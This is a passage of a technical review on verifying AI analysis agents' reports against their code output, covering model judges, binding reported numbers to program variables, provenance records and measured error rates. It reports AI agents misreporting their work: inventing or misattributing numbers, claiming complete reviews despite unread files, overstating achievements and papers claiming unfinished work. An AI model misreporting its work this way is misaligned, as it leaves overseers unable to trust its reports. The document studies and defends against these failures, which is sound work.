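In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to checking a report against the code's output. They took 50 claims from their research agent's final report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when given the agent's record, but only 0.268 when given the report alone, so without the record it found at most about a third of them.

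The same model did less well on the records of two other agents. The evidence was usually there, but it was hard to find:

- One report had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another output for the true value.
- Another claim had a true value that appeared in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and 5 of 9 audits caught the change.
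- One report had dropped a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence lay scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues designed the record that did best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the misses suggest giving the judge an index that links each result to the run and file that produced it.

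### Letting the judge run code

The files in a record can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, started with 74 correct scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a report, and made a faulty version of each set. In 49 of the faulty sets, the files disagreed with one another. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results file and the report, off by either 5% or a factor of a thousand.

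A program that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent sets and none of the 25 consistent ones. A model judge, which read each set four times, flagged 23 of the 25 consistent sets. It usually worked out the right answer from the code, for example calculating 1 where the report gave 1,000. In two of the 23 cases, its calculation was wrong.

Rerunning the programs is a more reliable way to find such errors. In Dong's test, rerunning missed four faults, all because the correct output was so close to zero that the comparison's default tolerance hid the change. The test files were small enough for a model to work through by hand, which is often impossible with real data.

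The judge also flagged 12 of the 74 clean sets. Dong read these flags and found that 8 identified real defects he had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The other 4 flags were wrong.

Fei and colleagues compared two ways of judging the same research runs. Claude Opus 5, prompted once with only the transcript, agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.53. A judge that could open every file and run code reached 0.75. But this judge also followed detailed grading rules, and a program sent back its weaker analyses, so access to files and code may not explain the whole improvement.

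### Checking claims and quoting evidence

A judge can assess the whole report at once or one claim at a time. *FaithLens* (2025) found that splitting statements into simpler facts improved detection somewhat, but took two to four times as long and cost correspondingly more.

Splitting the report into claims does not help much with omissions, because a missing result produces no claim to check. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that when an answer had to be complete, judges that split it into claims did worse than judges that read it whole. Splitting the reference material instead, and checking whether the answer covered each part, worked better. On one set of questions, this was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judging the answer whole, and used less than 30% more tokens.

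The judge should check each claim in an analysis report against the record, then check that each main result in the record appears in the report. The second check would catch a customer loyalty report that mentions the lower churn but leaves out the lower spending.

The judge should also quote the evidence for each verdict, for example:

```
claim:    Treatment customers spent $412.40 on average.
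evidence: run 1, line 3: "treatment   4987        398.7   0.0713"
verdict:  contradicted
```

A program can then confirm that the quoted line exists. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind. The judge has to cite numbered evidence records and may not treat the agent's own claims as proof. If the evidence is missing, ambiguous or older than a relevant change, the judge must answer "unknown". A program also changes any other verdict to "unknown" if the judge cites no valid evidence for it.

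A judge can quote the record accurately and still give a poor verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then often ruled against evidence they had just written down. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) found a similar problem with scores. A judge marked 22 of 23 inserted problems as critical but did not lower its scores as far as the grading rules required. The paper suggests having models produce only the findings and a program calculate the overall verdict from them.

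### How well models locate the wrong words

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the exact words in an answer that don't match a tool's output. The dataset contains correct answers and four types of error. In the constructed examples below, a user has asked for the churn rate in each group of the loyalty trial.

| Error type | Example | Share of unfaithful real answers |
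|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch: contradicts the output | "Treatment churn was 7.31%." | 14.2% |
| Overgeneration: adds unsupported content | "Treatment churn was 7.13%, which is low for this industry." | 29.8% |
| Undergeneration: omits something the user needed | "Control churn was 8.04%." | 32.7% |
| Missing tool: claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | "I have emailed these figures to your team." | 23.3% |

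Ivanov and colleagues created many of the errors by editing existing conversations. Often they changed the tool's output and left the answer unchanged. Changing a value in the output made an accurate answer wrong, and deleting a field left part of the answer without support. A language model made some of the edits and a program made others.

In the first version, 99% of the missing-tool answers ended with an offer that began "Would you like". A detector could have learned to look for that phrase, so the team rewrote those endings. Ten annotators then checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

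For the real answers, four open-weight models with 2 to 26 billion parameters continued 2,500 conversations from the point where the tool returned its output. They produced 9,163 usable answers. Two models judged each answer, and GPT-4o reviewed those both had flagged, along with 15% of their disagreements. This identified 2,155 unfaithful answers, or about 24%.

Most of these were omissions, additions or offers. Only about 3% of all the answers contradicted a value in the output. Both figures are rough. The judges saw at most 2,500 characters of each output, so they could have mistaken a correct value from further down for an invented one. On the other hand, most answers that only one judge flagged never got a third opinion.

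Ivanov and colleagues then scored how well models marked which words were wrong, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored between 66 and 68 on average, but only 51 to 56 on contradicted values. Adding five worked examples to the prompt changed the averages by two points or less. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ToolHACE scored about 79 on average and 72 on contradicted values, although it may have partly learned how the dataset's errors were made.

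A model got credit only if the words it marked overlapped with the true error by at least 75%, so marking "was 7.31%" instead of "7.31%" would earn none. But the scores also leave out answers where the model chose the wrong type of error, so finding and locating a mistake is harder than they suggest. All three prompted models did worst on contradicted values, which are also the easiest category for ordinary code to check.

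### Two reviews that went wrong

In a test for KDnuggets, Nate Rosidi had a model review an analysis without such rules. He opened a new session, pasted in the model's earlier answer, attached the same data and asked the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives.

In the review of the delivery data, the model ran code and corrected the invented "22 of 50 orders" to 22 of 40, and the number of pending orders from 28 to 18. It then approved the claim that shipping was getting faster. First-week orders had taken an average of 3.2 days to arrive after shipping, and third-week orders only 1.0. But by the end of the data, only 3 of the 10 third-week orders had arrived, compared with 12 of the 15 first-week orders. The average left out the slower third-week orders because they were still on their way.

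Rosidi calls the conclusion backwards, although these figures don't show that shipping got slower either. The model had just counted the 18 undelivered orders that explained the apparent trend. It also approved 2.6 days as the average delivery time, but that was the time from shipping to delivery. Rosidi had asked about the time from placing the order, which averaged 6.1 days. Both claims matched the output, so a judge that only compared the report with the record would have approved them too.

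In the other case, the original answer gave average heights of 176.5 cm for Olympic medallists and 176.2 cm for other Olympic athletes, and concluded that height barely mattered. The second model reviewed this answer without running code. It correctly pointed out that another figure was a count of records rather than athletes, but it also replaced 176.2 with 175.5, called the original a major error and concluded that taller athletes did seem more likely to win medals.

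Rosidi found no consistent way of grouping the data that gives 175.5. The review also did not mention the main weakness of the comparison, which was that 226 of the 352 rows had no height.

Two reviews are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest treating a reviewer's correction as a new claim and accepting it only if the log contains the code that produced it.

### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

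A second model is most useful when it can check something the agent ignored or redo a step the agent got wrong. If the second model reads the same misleading text in the same way, it will approve the mistake.

| Mismatch | Likely result of a check by a model |
|---|---|
| Invented number or experiment | Caught, if the record is complete and easy to search |
| Same wrong value in the log, results and report | Caught, if the judge can recompute it |
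| Misattributed number | Often missed, because a similar result in the record seems to support it |
| Misread table | Sometimes missed, because the judge can misread the same row |
| Output that hides a failure or leaves out data | Missed, unless the judge examines the code or data behind it |
| Faithful answer to the wrong question | Often missed, because every number matches |

Claude Opus 5.5, for example, accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers in *Beyond fabrication*. The critic that checked answers about tables at first accepted a misread medal count. The three models in the test by Jeffries accepted every false answer that rested on misleading tool output.

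Using a model from another company may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two responses was better, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Three judges that agree therefore provide less evidence than three independent checks would.

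A judge can also adopt errors from an earlier verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which judges moved their scores towards earlier ones they could see, even when told in the prompt to ignore them. The judge should therefore not see another checker's verdict or the agent's claim that it has verified everything.

### A working order

Code should do the checks that it can do exactly, and a model should handle the claims that require interpretation:

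1. Match the reported numbers to the record with a program, using the rounding rule, the stated units and the labels. Recompute differences and trends, and rerun the analysis if that is affordable.
2. Give a model the remaining claims, including descriptions of experiments and the wording of conclusions. Let it open the complete outputs and run code, and require a quotation for each verdict. Ask it separately whether the report leaves out an important result and whether the analysis answers the user's question.
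3. Have a person check any claim that the model rejects or marks as unknown, and any claim on which the program and the model disagree. The person should also check the claims that matter most to the decision, even if both accept them.

*Beyond fabrication* recommends a similar order. Its results for the 129 numbers that both its program and Claude Opus 5.5 checked show how the work would divide:

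| Accepted by | Numbers | Of those, traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Program and model | 52 | 51 |
| Model only | 50 | 40 |
| Program only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 |

If a person checked every number that the program and the model did not both accept, they would have to check 77 of the 129. Trusting the model on the 50 that it alone accepted would reduce this to 27, but would let 10 unsupported numbers through. The five that only the program accepted were all unsupported, so having the model check the matched numbers as well is worthwhile. The proportions would be different in an ordinary report, because this sample was weighted towards numbers that the program accepted.

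The person can also use the model during the final step. Queen and colleagues gave two groups of four reviewers an hour to find errors inserted in a paper. Reviewers with the paper and code submitted 21 findings, of which 1 matched an inserted error. Reviewers who also had a model auditor and the full record submitted 33 findings, of which 14 matched an inserted error. The groups were tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from the fuller record.

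In one session, the auditor reported a numerical error, and the reviewer challenged it by pointing to a figure in the paper. The auditor had confused two quantities and withdrew the finding. A model may also withdraw a correct finding when challenged, so the reviewer should settle a dispute by checking the evidence, whether or not the model withdraws its claim.

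## Writing reports whose numbers come directly from variables

If the model never types a number, it cannot mistype one. Binding means inserting a number into the text from a program variable instead of having the model type it. The model writes the sentence and leaves a placeholder for the number, and ordinary code fills it in. For the loyalty offer, the agent could run this:

```python
churn = customers.groupby("group")["cancelled"].mean()

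print(
    f"Churn was {churn['treatment']:.2%} in the treatment group "
    f"and {churn['control']:.2%} in the control group."
)
```

It prints:

```
Churn was 7.13% in the treatment group and 8.04% in the control group.
```

The code `:.2%` makes Python multiply the value by 100, round it to two decimal places and add a percent sign. Because Python does this to the unrounded value, the agent can't round twice or turn 0.0713 into "0.07%". If the agent removes the company's test accounts and runs the code again, the new sentence gives 7.35% and 8.27%, and nobody has to replace the old figures by hand.

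### From inline code to computed words

Statisticians were writing reports this way long before language models could. Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch introduced in 2002, lets an author include code written in the statistical language R in a document. The author writes `\Sexpr{...}` in the middle of a sentence, and Sweave replaces it with the result of the code inside the braces whenever someone builds the document. Two later tools, R Markdown and Quarto, work in much the same way.

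In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compute words as well as numbers from the data. A small function compares two values and returns "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging". In one example, the text changes from "does not further improve" to "further improves" when the experimental results change. A reader can also point at a phrase to highlight the data behind it.

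Their tool uses a language model to convert finished text into such a document by writing the code for each phrase. GPT-4o, by now an old model, succeeded 74.9% of the time when it knew what text the code should produce, and 57.1% when it did not. It succeeded on 97% of minimum and maximum claims, but only 20% of differences and none of the rankings. The task is easier for an analysis agent because it can link each number to its variable just after computing it.

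### How VeriGraph links a claim to the data

VeriGraph, the system that Jin and colleagues built, makes binding part of the analysis. The agent has three extra commands, which it uses inside its Python code. For the loyalty offer, it might write:

```python
churn = customers.groupby("group")["cancelled"].mean()

c1 = bind("Treatment churn was {t:.2%}.", t=churn["treatment"])
c2 = bind("Control churn was {c:.2%}.", c=churn["control"])
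c3 = infer(
    premises=[c1, c2],
    conclusion="A smaller share of treatment customers cancelled.",
    reasoning="The treatment rate is below the control rate.",
)
submit_answer([c1, c2, c3])
```

1. **Tracing.** VeriGraph compares the variables in memory before and after each piece of code runs, and reads the code to find which variables each new one used. Here `churn` depends on `customers`, which came from the data file. The system keeps the original files and all the code in order, so a checker can rerun everything up to the point where a variable appeared.
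2. **Bind.** VeriGraph fills the placeholder and saves the sentence as a claim, together with the variable's name and its value at that moment. It rejects a sentence that has no placeholder.
3. **Infer.** The agent draws a conclusion from earlier claims, and has to list those claims and explain its reasoning.
4. **Submit.** The agent chooses its final claims. VeriGraph then follows the links backwards and keeps only what supports them.

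The result is a graph that leads from the raw data to the conclusion:

```
customers.csv → customers → churn → c1 (7.13%) → c3
                                  → c2 (8.04%) → c3
```

A reader who doubts the conclusion can check the two rates, then the code that computed them.

The model still types some numbers itself. The conclusion in an `infer` command is plain text, and in one of the paper's examples the agent typed three percentages into it. For a long report, a language model also rewrites the final claims as prose. Its prompt tells it not to invent facts, but it generates every number again and could get one wrong.

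### Training and the Grounding Rate

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use these commands. A larger model first solved data questions with VeriGraph, and they trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 40,000 examples from those runs. They then trained it on about 12,000 more questions, rewarding code that ran without errors, inferences that followed from their premises, and good final answers.

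To measure the effect, they defined a Grounding Rate. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims, a program picks out the evidence most relevant to each claim, and a model judge decides whether that evidence is enough to support it:

$$\text{Grounding Rate} = \frac{\text{claims the judge found supported}}{\text{all claims in the answers}}$$

VeriGraph reached 87.61%, while nine ordinary agents that ran code scored between 59.52% and 78.52%. The table shows some of these results alongside each system's overall question-answering score.

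| System | Grounding Rate | Overall task score |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary agent | 78.52% | 72.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary agent | 73.57% | 73.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary agent | 59.52% | 62.35 |
| VeriGraph, without training on complete runs | 95.01% | 37.78 |

VeriGraph's Grounding Rate is about 9 points higher than the best rate among the ordinary agents. The paper's headline figure of 14 points compares VeriGraph with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best task score of those agents but not the best Grounding Rate.

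The rate needs a task score beside it because the version in the last row supported nearly everything it wrote but answered few questions well.

The rate measures how much support the judge can find in the evidence each method exposes. For an ordinary agent, that evidence is the whole run, including its thoughts, code and output, while for VeriGraph it is a short list of claims, many of them worded almost exactly like the answer. On short questions, the answer is one of the claims in the graph, so the judge may be comparing a sentence with a copy of itself. Part of VeriGraph's lead could therefore come from evidence that is easier to search. The judge also sees only the claims, not the variables behind them, so a bound sentence that misdescribes its variable can still count as grounded.

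### Choosing which numbers to report

Binding a number to a variable fixes its digits, but the model still decides which numbers to report. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested claim-locked reporting, in which a program makes that decision too. Before the model writes anything, the program takes finished statistical results and sets each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly the report may word it. The program inserts the numbers, and the model writes only the sentences that connect the claims.

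They compared claim-locked reporting with a template that also had fixed wording, but whose slots the model filled by picking values from the results. They used both methods to write reports about brain scans several times from the same data. The numbers in repeated reports overlapped by 61.1% with the template, compared with 98.5% with claim-locked reporting and 32.3% with free writing. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the template and claim-locked reporting is wide, from 15 to 60 points. The paper acknowledges that numbers can be consistent across reports and still be wrong.

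In the second test, human reviewers checked whether summaries of clinical trials gave the right direction of effect. Among summaries with a clear direction, the template reversed it in 17 of 119 (14.3%), free writing in 14 of 117 (12.0%) and claim-locked reporting in none of 116. The claim-locked result was to be expected, because the program took the direction from the dataset's labels. The template's result shows that fixed wording offers little protection when a model fills the slots.

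Some numbers need to be reported together, as one of the brain-scan results shows. The analysis found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese and normal-weight people. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, which they had also used to define the groups, only 8 remained. A report that gave only the first number would match the output, but a reader could conclude that obesity had an effect separate from body mass index. Claim-locked reporting puts both numbers in one claim and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

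### Binding stored measurements to their files

Tracing a claim back to a spreadsheet is of limited use if someone typed the spreadsheet's numbers by hand. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) looked for this problem in a materials laboratory's digital notebook by tracing 26 stored values from six studies that people had entered by hand. One coating was recorded as 319.4 metres thick. Of the 26 values, 13 matched what the notebook's software read from the attached instrument files, 4 differed, and 9 had no counterpart the software could read.

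They then changed the notebook so that each value is stored with its source. The source of a measurement is the instrument file and the version of the program that read it, and the source of a calculated value is its formula and inputs. If someone edits a measurement by hand, the notebook relabels it as manual. A drift check rereads every file, repeats the calculations and flags any value that has changed.

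Language-model agents used the new version to record 46 values across two studies. Every value passed the drift check. A separate script, which did not use the notebook's file readers, reproduced 44 of them exactly and the other two to within about 10%.

The result shows that the links work, but it provides little evidence of how often values drift in practice. The agents had just recorded the values, so files and programs had almost no time to change. Both studies came from the same laboratory, and Penkov owns the company that makes the notebook.

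The check also can't show that a measurement was good. The measured thickness of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on which areas of the surface the agent compared. The notebook stores the chosen areas, so anyone can repeat the measurement, but a person still has to judge whether those areas were a sensible choice.

### Keeping records without binding

XCIENTIST, the research system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, keeps detailed records but does not insert the numbers in its reports directly from variables. It sets out the comparisons and result files that each experiment must produce, and separate checkers inspect them before the work moves on. A model then writes the report, and an audit compares it with the code, results and cited papers. The system repairs the problems it finds, in up to three rounds.

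The paper defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments that are supposed to support it. Its audit covered three kinds of support in each of three research projects. XCIENTIST's nine rates of claim drift ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. Its rates for the link between experiments and conclusions, the kind of support closest to this report's subject, ranged from 3.6% to 7.5%, compared with 10.0% to 50.0% for three other research systems.

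These rates also count claims that the audit could not verify. Of XCIENTIST's 362 checks, 3 found a confirmed mismatch and 26 were unverifiable. EvoScientist, one of the other systems, had a confirmed mismatch in 1 of 111 checks, about the same rate, but 56 more were unverifiable.

A second review with web access settled most of the open cases. Together, the first audit and this review found 4 mismatches in 362 checks for XCIENTIST (1%) and 48 in 344 for the other three systems combined (14%). XCIENTIST therefore seems to have made fewer unsupported claims as well as keeping better records. However, each system was judged on its own claims, which may have differed in difficulty, and language models did most of the judging. People reviewed 20 of the checks and kept 14 of the labels.

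### Errors that binding does not prevent

If a failed call leaves a table empty and the code computes a zero from it, a report that takes its numbers from variables will print that zero, so the agent still has to disclose failed calls. The report can also use the wrong variable, the variable can hold the wrong value, or the surrounding text can misdescribe the number.

A report can take a number directly from a variable and still describe it wrongly. In one example from Jin and colleagues, an agent analysing card payments bound the average of a column called `rate` to a claim that the average fee was 54.3%. The digits match the data, but no payment company could take more than half of every sale. The column probably holds hundredths of a percent, which would make the average fee about 0.54%. The paper presents the claim as an example of traceability and does not mention the unit.

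**The wrong variable.** This line binds a misattributed number:

```python
print(f"Treatment customers spent ${spend['control']:.2f} on average.")
```

The code prints 412.40 dollars, the control group's mean. A checker can at least find the mistake by comparing the variable's name in the code with the sentence.

A reference to the wrong variable is harder to notice when both variables happen to hold the same value, because the printed sentence is then correct. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) warns about this case. Piscitelli and colleagues found an example in which the code looked up a model called LSTM2 instead of LSTM. They exposed the error by changing the data and checking whether the text changed as it should. At least one error of this general kind appeared in 121 of their 300 test runs. A checker could test the loyalty report the same way, by raising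 only the treatment group's spending.

**A stale variable.** Binding inserts whatever value the variable holds, even if the data have changed since the code computed it:

```python
treatment_churn = churn["treatment"]
customers = customers[~customers["is_test"]]
print(f"Without the test accounts, treatment churn was {treatment_churn:.2%}.")
```

This code prints 7.13% instead of 7.35% because it computes the rate before it removes the test accounts, so even a clean rerun would print the same wrong number. VeriGraph has the same weakness, since a claim keeps the value it had when it was bound. A system can flag the problem, as the laboratory notebook does when an input to a calculated value changes.

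**Unsupported words.** Suppose the agent writes this template:

```python
print(f"Churn was sharply lower in the treatment group, at {churn['treatment']:.2%}.")
```

If new data raise treatment churn to 8.50% and leave control churn at 8.04%, the number will update but "sharply lower" will not. The agent can compute the comparison as well:

```python
t, c = churn["treatment"], churn["control"]
word = "lower than" if t < c else "higher than" if t > c else "the same as"
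print(f"Treatment churn was {word} control churn ({t:.2%} against {c:.2%}).")
```

"Sharply" would also need a threshold, and Piscitelli and colleagues expect such words to be hard to compute because their meaning depends on context. In the card-payment example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that three fraud rates exceeded the overall 7.79% "by a large margin", although one was 10%. VeriGraph accepted this because the reasoning is free text.

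Rules about wording can reduce unqualified claims. In the brain-scan reports, Fan and colleagues counted 2.25 sentences per report that made a strong claim without qualification when the template was used, and 0.75 with claim-locked reporting. Without the rules on risky claims, their system averaged 1.40, so the rules accounted for part of the improvement.

### What binding costs

For a short analysis, binding adds a few lines of code. The larger systems need much more preparation. Claim-locked reporting requires someone to define the possible claims, the names they can refer to and the rules for risky wording for each field. This work is worthwhile for a monthly report that keeps the same structure, but probably not for a single question about a spreadsheet.

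Once the preparation is done, writing can be faster. In a test with one model, Fan and colleagues found that a claim-locked report took a median of 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for writing followed by a check and a rewrite. VeriGraph does its binding during the analysis and took longer than ordinary agents on tasks that needed a lot of evidence.

The evidence on fluency is limited. A model judge scored VeriGraph's research reports 3.56 out of 5 for format. As ordinary agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.51 and Qwen3-8B, the model VeriGraph is built on, scored 3.41. VeriGraph's low score therefore seems to reflect the small model more than the binding of numbers to variables, though Jin and colleagues suggest that the judge preferred free prose.

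These methods also work only if the model follows them. Before its training, the 8-billion-parameter model often left out the required commands or finished without submitting any claims. The more capable agents in the materials laboratory also put their results in free text when the notebook offered no way to link a value to its source. In the two later studies, they had the tools to do so and written instructions to use them, and they stored every value with its source.

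A model can also report invented numbers while following the rules. It could write `p = 0.03` in its code and then bind `p`. VeriGraph requires at least one placeholder in each bound sentence, but the model could still type other numbers beside it. A program can catch the simplest cases by rejecting digits outside placeholders, except in dates and names, and by listing any bound variable that does not depend on the data.

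Much of the conflict between binding numbers to variables and writing fluent prose comes from editing the text after the numbers are in place. An agent can avoid this by editing the template first, while it still contains placeholders such as `{treatment_churn}`. A program then confirms that every placeholder is still there and fills them in as the last step. This lets the model rearrange sentences without retyping any numbers, but a checker should still read the finished report because an edit may have moved a placeholder into a sentence about the wrong group.

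## How often reports diverge from outputs

A study of misreporting can count wrong claims, or it can count reports that contain at least one wrong claim. The two rates can be far apart. If each claim is wrong with probability $p$ and errors occur independently, the chance that a report with $n$ claims contains at least one error is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a report contains at least one wrong claim is 18% with 10 claims, 55% with 40 and 87% with 100. The rate per claim is more useful for comparing two models that write reports of different lengths, while the rate per report helps a manager decide whether to pass reports on unchecked.

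Errors tend to cluster because one misread column can make several sentences wrong. When errors cluster, fewer reports contain an error than the formula predicts, but each affected report contains more errors.

### Sampling, denominators and unresolved claims

An error rate describes only the reports that could have been sampled. For example, a company that examines only the reports its users complained about will learn which errors users notice, but not how often reports are wrong.

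*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks and found that they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the unread files. This range is easy to misquote because it is a share of incomplete runs, not of all runs. If a model left files unread in half its runs, a 96% rate would mean that 48% of all its runs ended in such a report.

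A checker can't resolve some claims because the record is incomplete or the wording is vague. Suppose a checker examines 100 claims and finds 80 faithful, 5 unfaithful and 15 unresolved. The error rate is 5% if the unresolved claims count as faithful, 5.9% if the checker leaves them out, and 20% if they count as unfaithful. A study should report the number of unresolved claims so readers can work out this range.

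### Numbers from a database

*DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurement closest to ordinary data analysis. Its system writes reports about armed conflict using the web and a database of 1.6 million events. GPT-5 plans the questions and writes SQL database queries. GPT-5.1 then drafts the report, checks it against the cited sources, revises it and polishes it.

The team randomly sampled 50 numbers that cited a database query, from 18 reports. For each one, an author of the paper inspected the query and the table it returned:

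| Question | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number match the query's result? | 43 (86%) | 2 (4%) | 5 (10%) |
| Does the query answer the question? | 47 (94%) | 3 (6%) | 0 |

10% of the numbers were unfaithful, although the author found no substantively wrong queries. The five errors arose between the query results and the finished report, even though the system had a fact-checking step. Some may have entered during polishing, which comes after fact-checking, but the paper does not break the errors down by kind.

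The sample is small. With 5 errors in 50 numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3% to 22%, assuming that errors in the same report are independent. If both numbers marked unsure were wrong, the rate would be 14%. Finding no wrong queries is also inconclusive, because even if 6% of queries were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain none about 5% of the time. Only one person seems to have labelled each number, and that person had helped build the system.

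Checking one number at a time also misses comparisons between incompatible numbers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for queries in the same report that should have defined a group, place or period the same way. Reports on 10 topics averaged 0.549 on a scale where 1 means full consistency, compared with 0.406 without a step designed to align the queries. In one report, a query counted events only in Sudan, while another query for the same regional claim had no country filter. Both numbers could match the output of their queries, but comparing them would be misleading.

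### Work reports by coding agents

Yang and colleagues, whose study included the example of the miscounted pending tasks, also measured how often coding agents' reports contain unfaithful claims. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each of the 435 sessions that had a usable one. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels.

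At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37.24% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 42%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share in the sample could be higher, because reports with only unresolved claims were counted as having no errors.

Scores from a later test in the paper imply that 484 of 2,356 labelled claims, or 20.5%, were unfaithful. The claims came from 409 of the reports, with an average of fewer than six per report. If the errors had been independent, about 73% of these reports would have contained at least one, so the errors were heavily concentrated in a minority of reports.

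Perhaps few of these errors involved numbers. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or corrected after a user challenged them, only 11 (3.2%) misreported a quantity, while 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The 3.2% is a share of known errors, not the chance that a reported number is wrong. It probably understates numerical errors, because users are more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a count that is slightly off. Analysis agents report far more numbers than coding agents, so their mix of errors should differ.

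In the challenged cases, the user wrote an average of 4.29 further messages, and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded time working to correct the misreport. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report and compare each one with the record. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

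| | Unfaithful claims found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 59.71% | 78.75% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. It missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline missed 195 and raised 78. The test doesn't show whether the gain came from listing the claims or from the description of common errors. The researchers warn that their labels may share mistakes with the detector.

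Some disagreements were about what counts as an error. One agent reported that installing a software package had generated a file. The file had been absent before, the installation succeeded, and such installations normally create it, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. A study that adopted the detector's stricter rule would find a higher error rate in the same reports.

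### Information that reports leave out

An agent can also write a faithful report that omits something important. In Xu and colleagues' study of coding tasks, models answering questions from the reports were 40.7 percentage points less accurate than models using the full execution record (95% confidence interval 37.3 to 43.8). The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so they usually had the missing information.

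The gap was smaller, but still large, at the end of successful tasks. For 30 bugs that the agents had fixed, readers answered 57.1% of the questions using the reports and 91.9% using the record. In one case, the agent had found that changing a password could cause a server error for certain users, but it never explained in its reports when this would happen.

Two annotators examined a sample of the unrecovered facts. One estimated that 55% of the gap came from facts the report mentioned in too little detail and 42% from facts it left out. The other estimated 59% and 34%. Adding a bare mention of a fact had no detectable effect on what readers could answer. When a model rewrote the reports from the full record at about the same length, accuracy rose by about 8 points.

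These figures measure missing information, not the number of false claims in the reports. The questions also covered more detail than most users would want, but the gap was still 36.1 points for questions that two models rated as relevant to supervising the work.

### Research papers, by model

*Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, compares scientific papers by nine agents on the same 15 tasks. GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against a list of integrity criteria. A criterion passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable, and a paper passed only if every criterion did.

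| Agent's model | Criteria passed | Papers failing integrity, of 15 | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 15 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 15 | 14 |
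| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15 | 11 |

The last column is the most relevant to executed output. Across all agents, 85 of the 135 papers (63%) contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The integrity check also found 90 papers that did not match their code and 68 that claimed work the agent had not completed.

The pass rate again depends on whether it is calculated by criterion or by paper. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of the criteria but only 4 of its 15 papers, because a paper fails if it fails any criterion. If a paper needed to pass only 90% of its criteria, 9 of Claude Opus 5.5's papers and 13 of GPT-6 Astra's would pass, but the six weakest agents would still have none.

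With only 15 papers per agent, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Even GPT-6 Astra's 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, and the second judge was more lenient. *Beyond fabrication* identifies no earlier study that checked integrity verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels.

### Investment memos

The investment memos studied by Luo and colleagues show how errors can add up in a long report even when the error rate per claim is low. Four agents wrote 1,440 memos covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. A program extracted 77,272 claims and compared them with the official filings and earnings documents that the agents had received. The error rates therefore measure how often memos contradict their source documents, not the output of code.

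The last column below applies the formula for independent errors to each agent's error rate and average number of claims.

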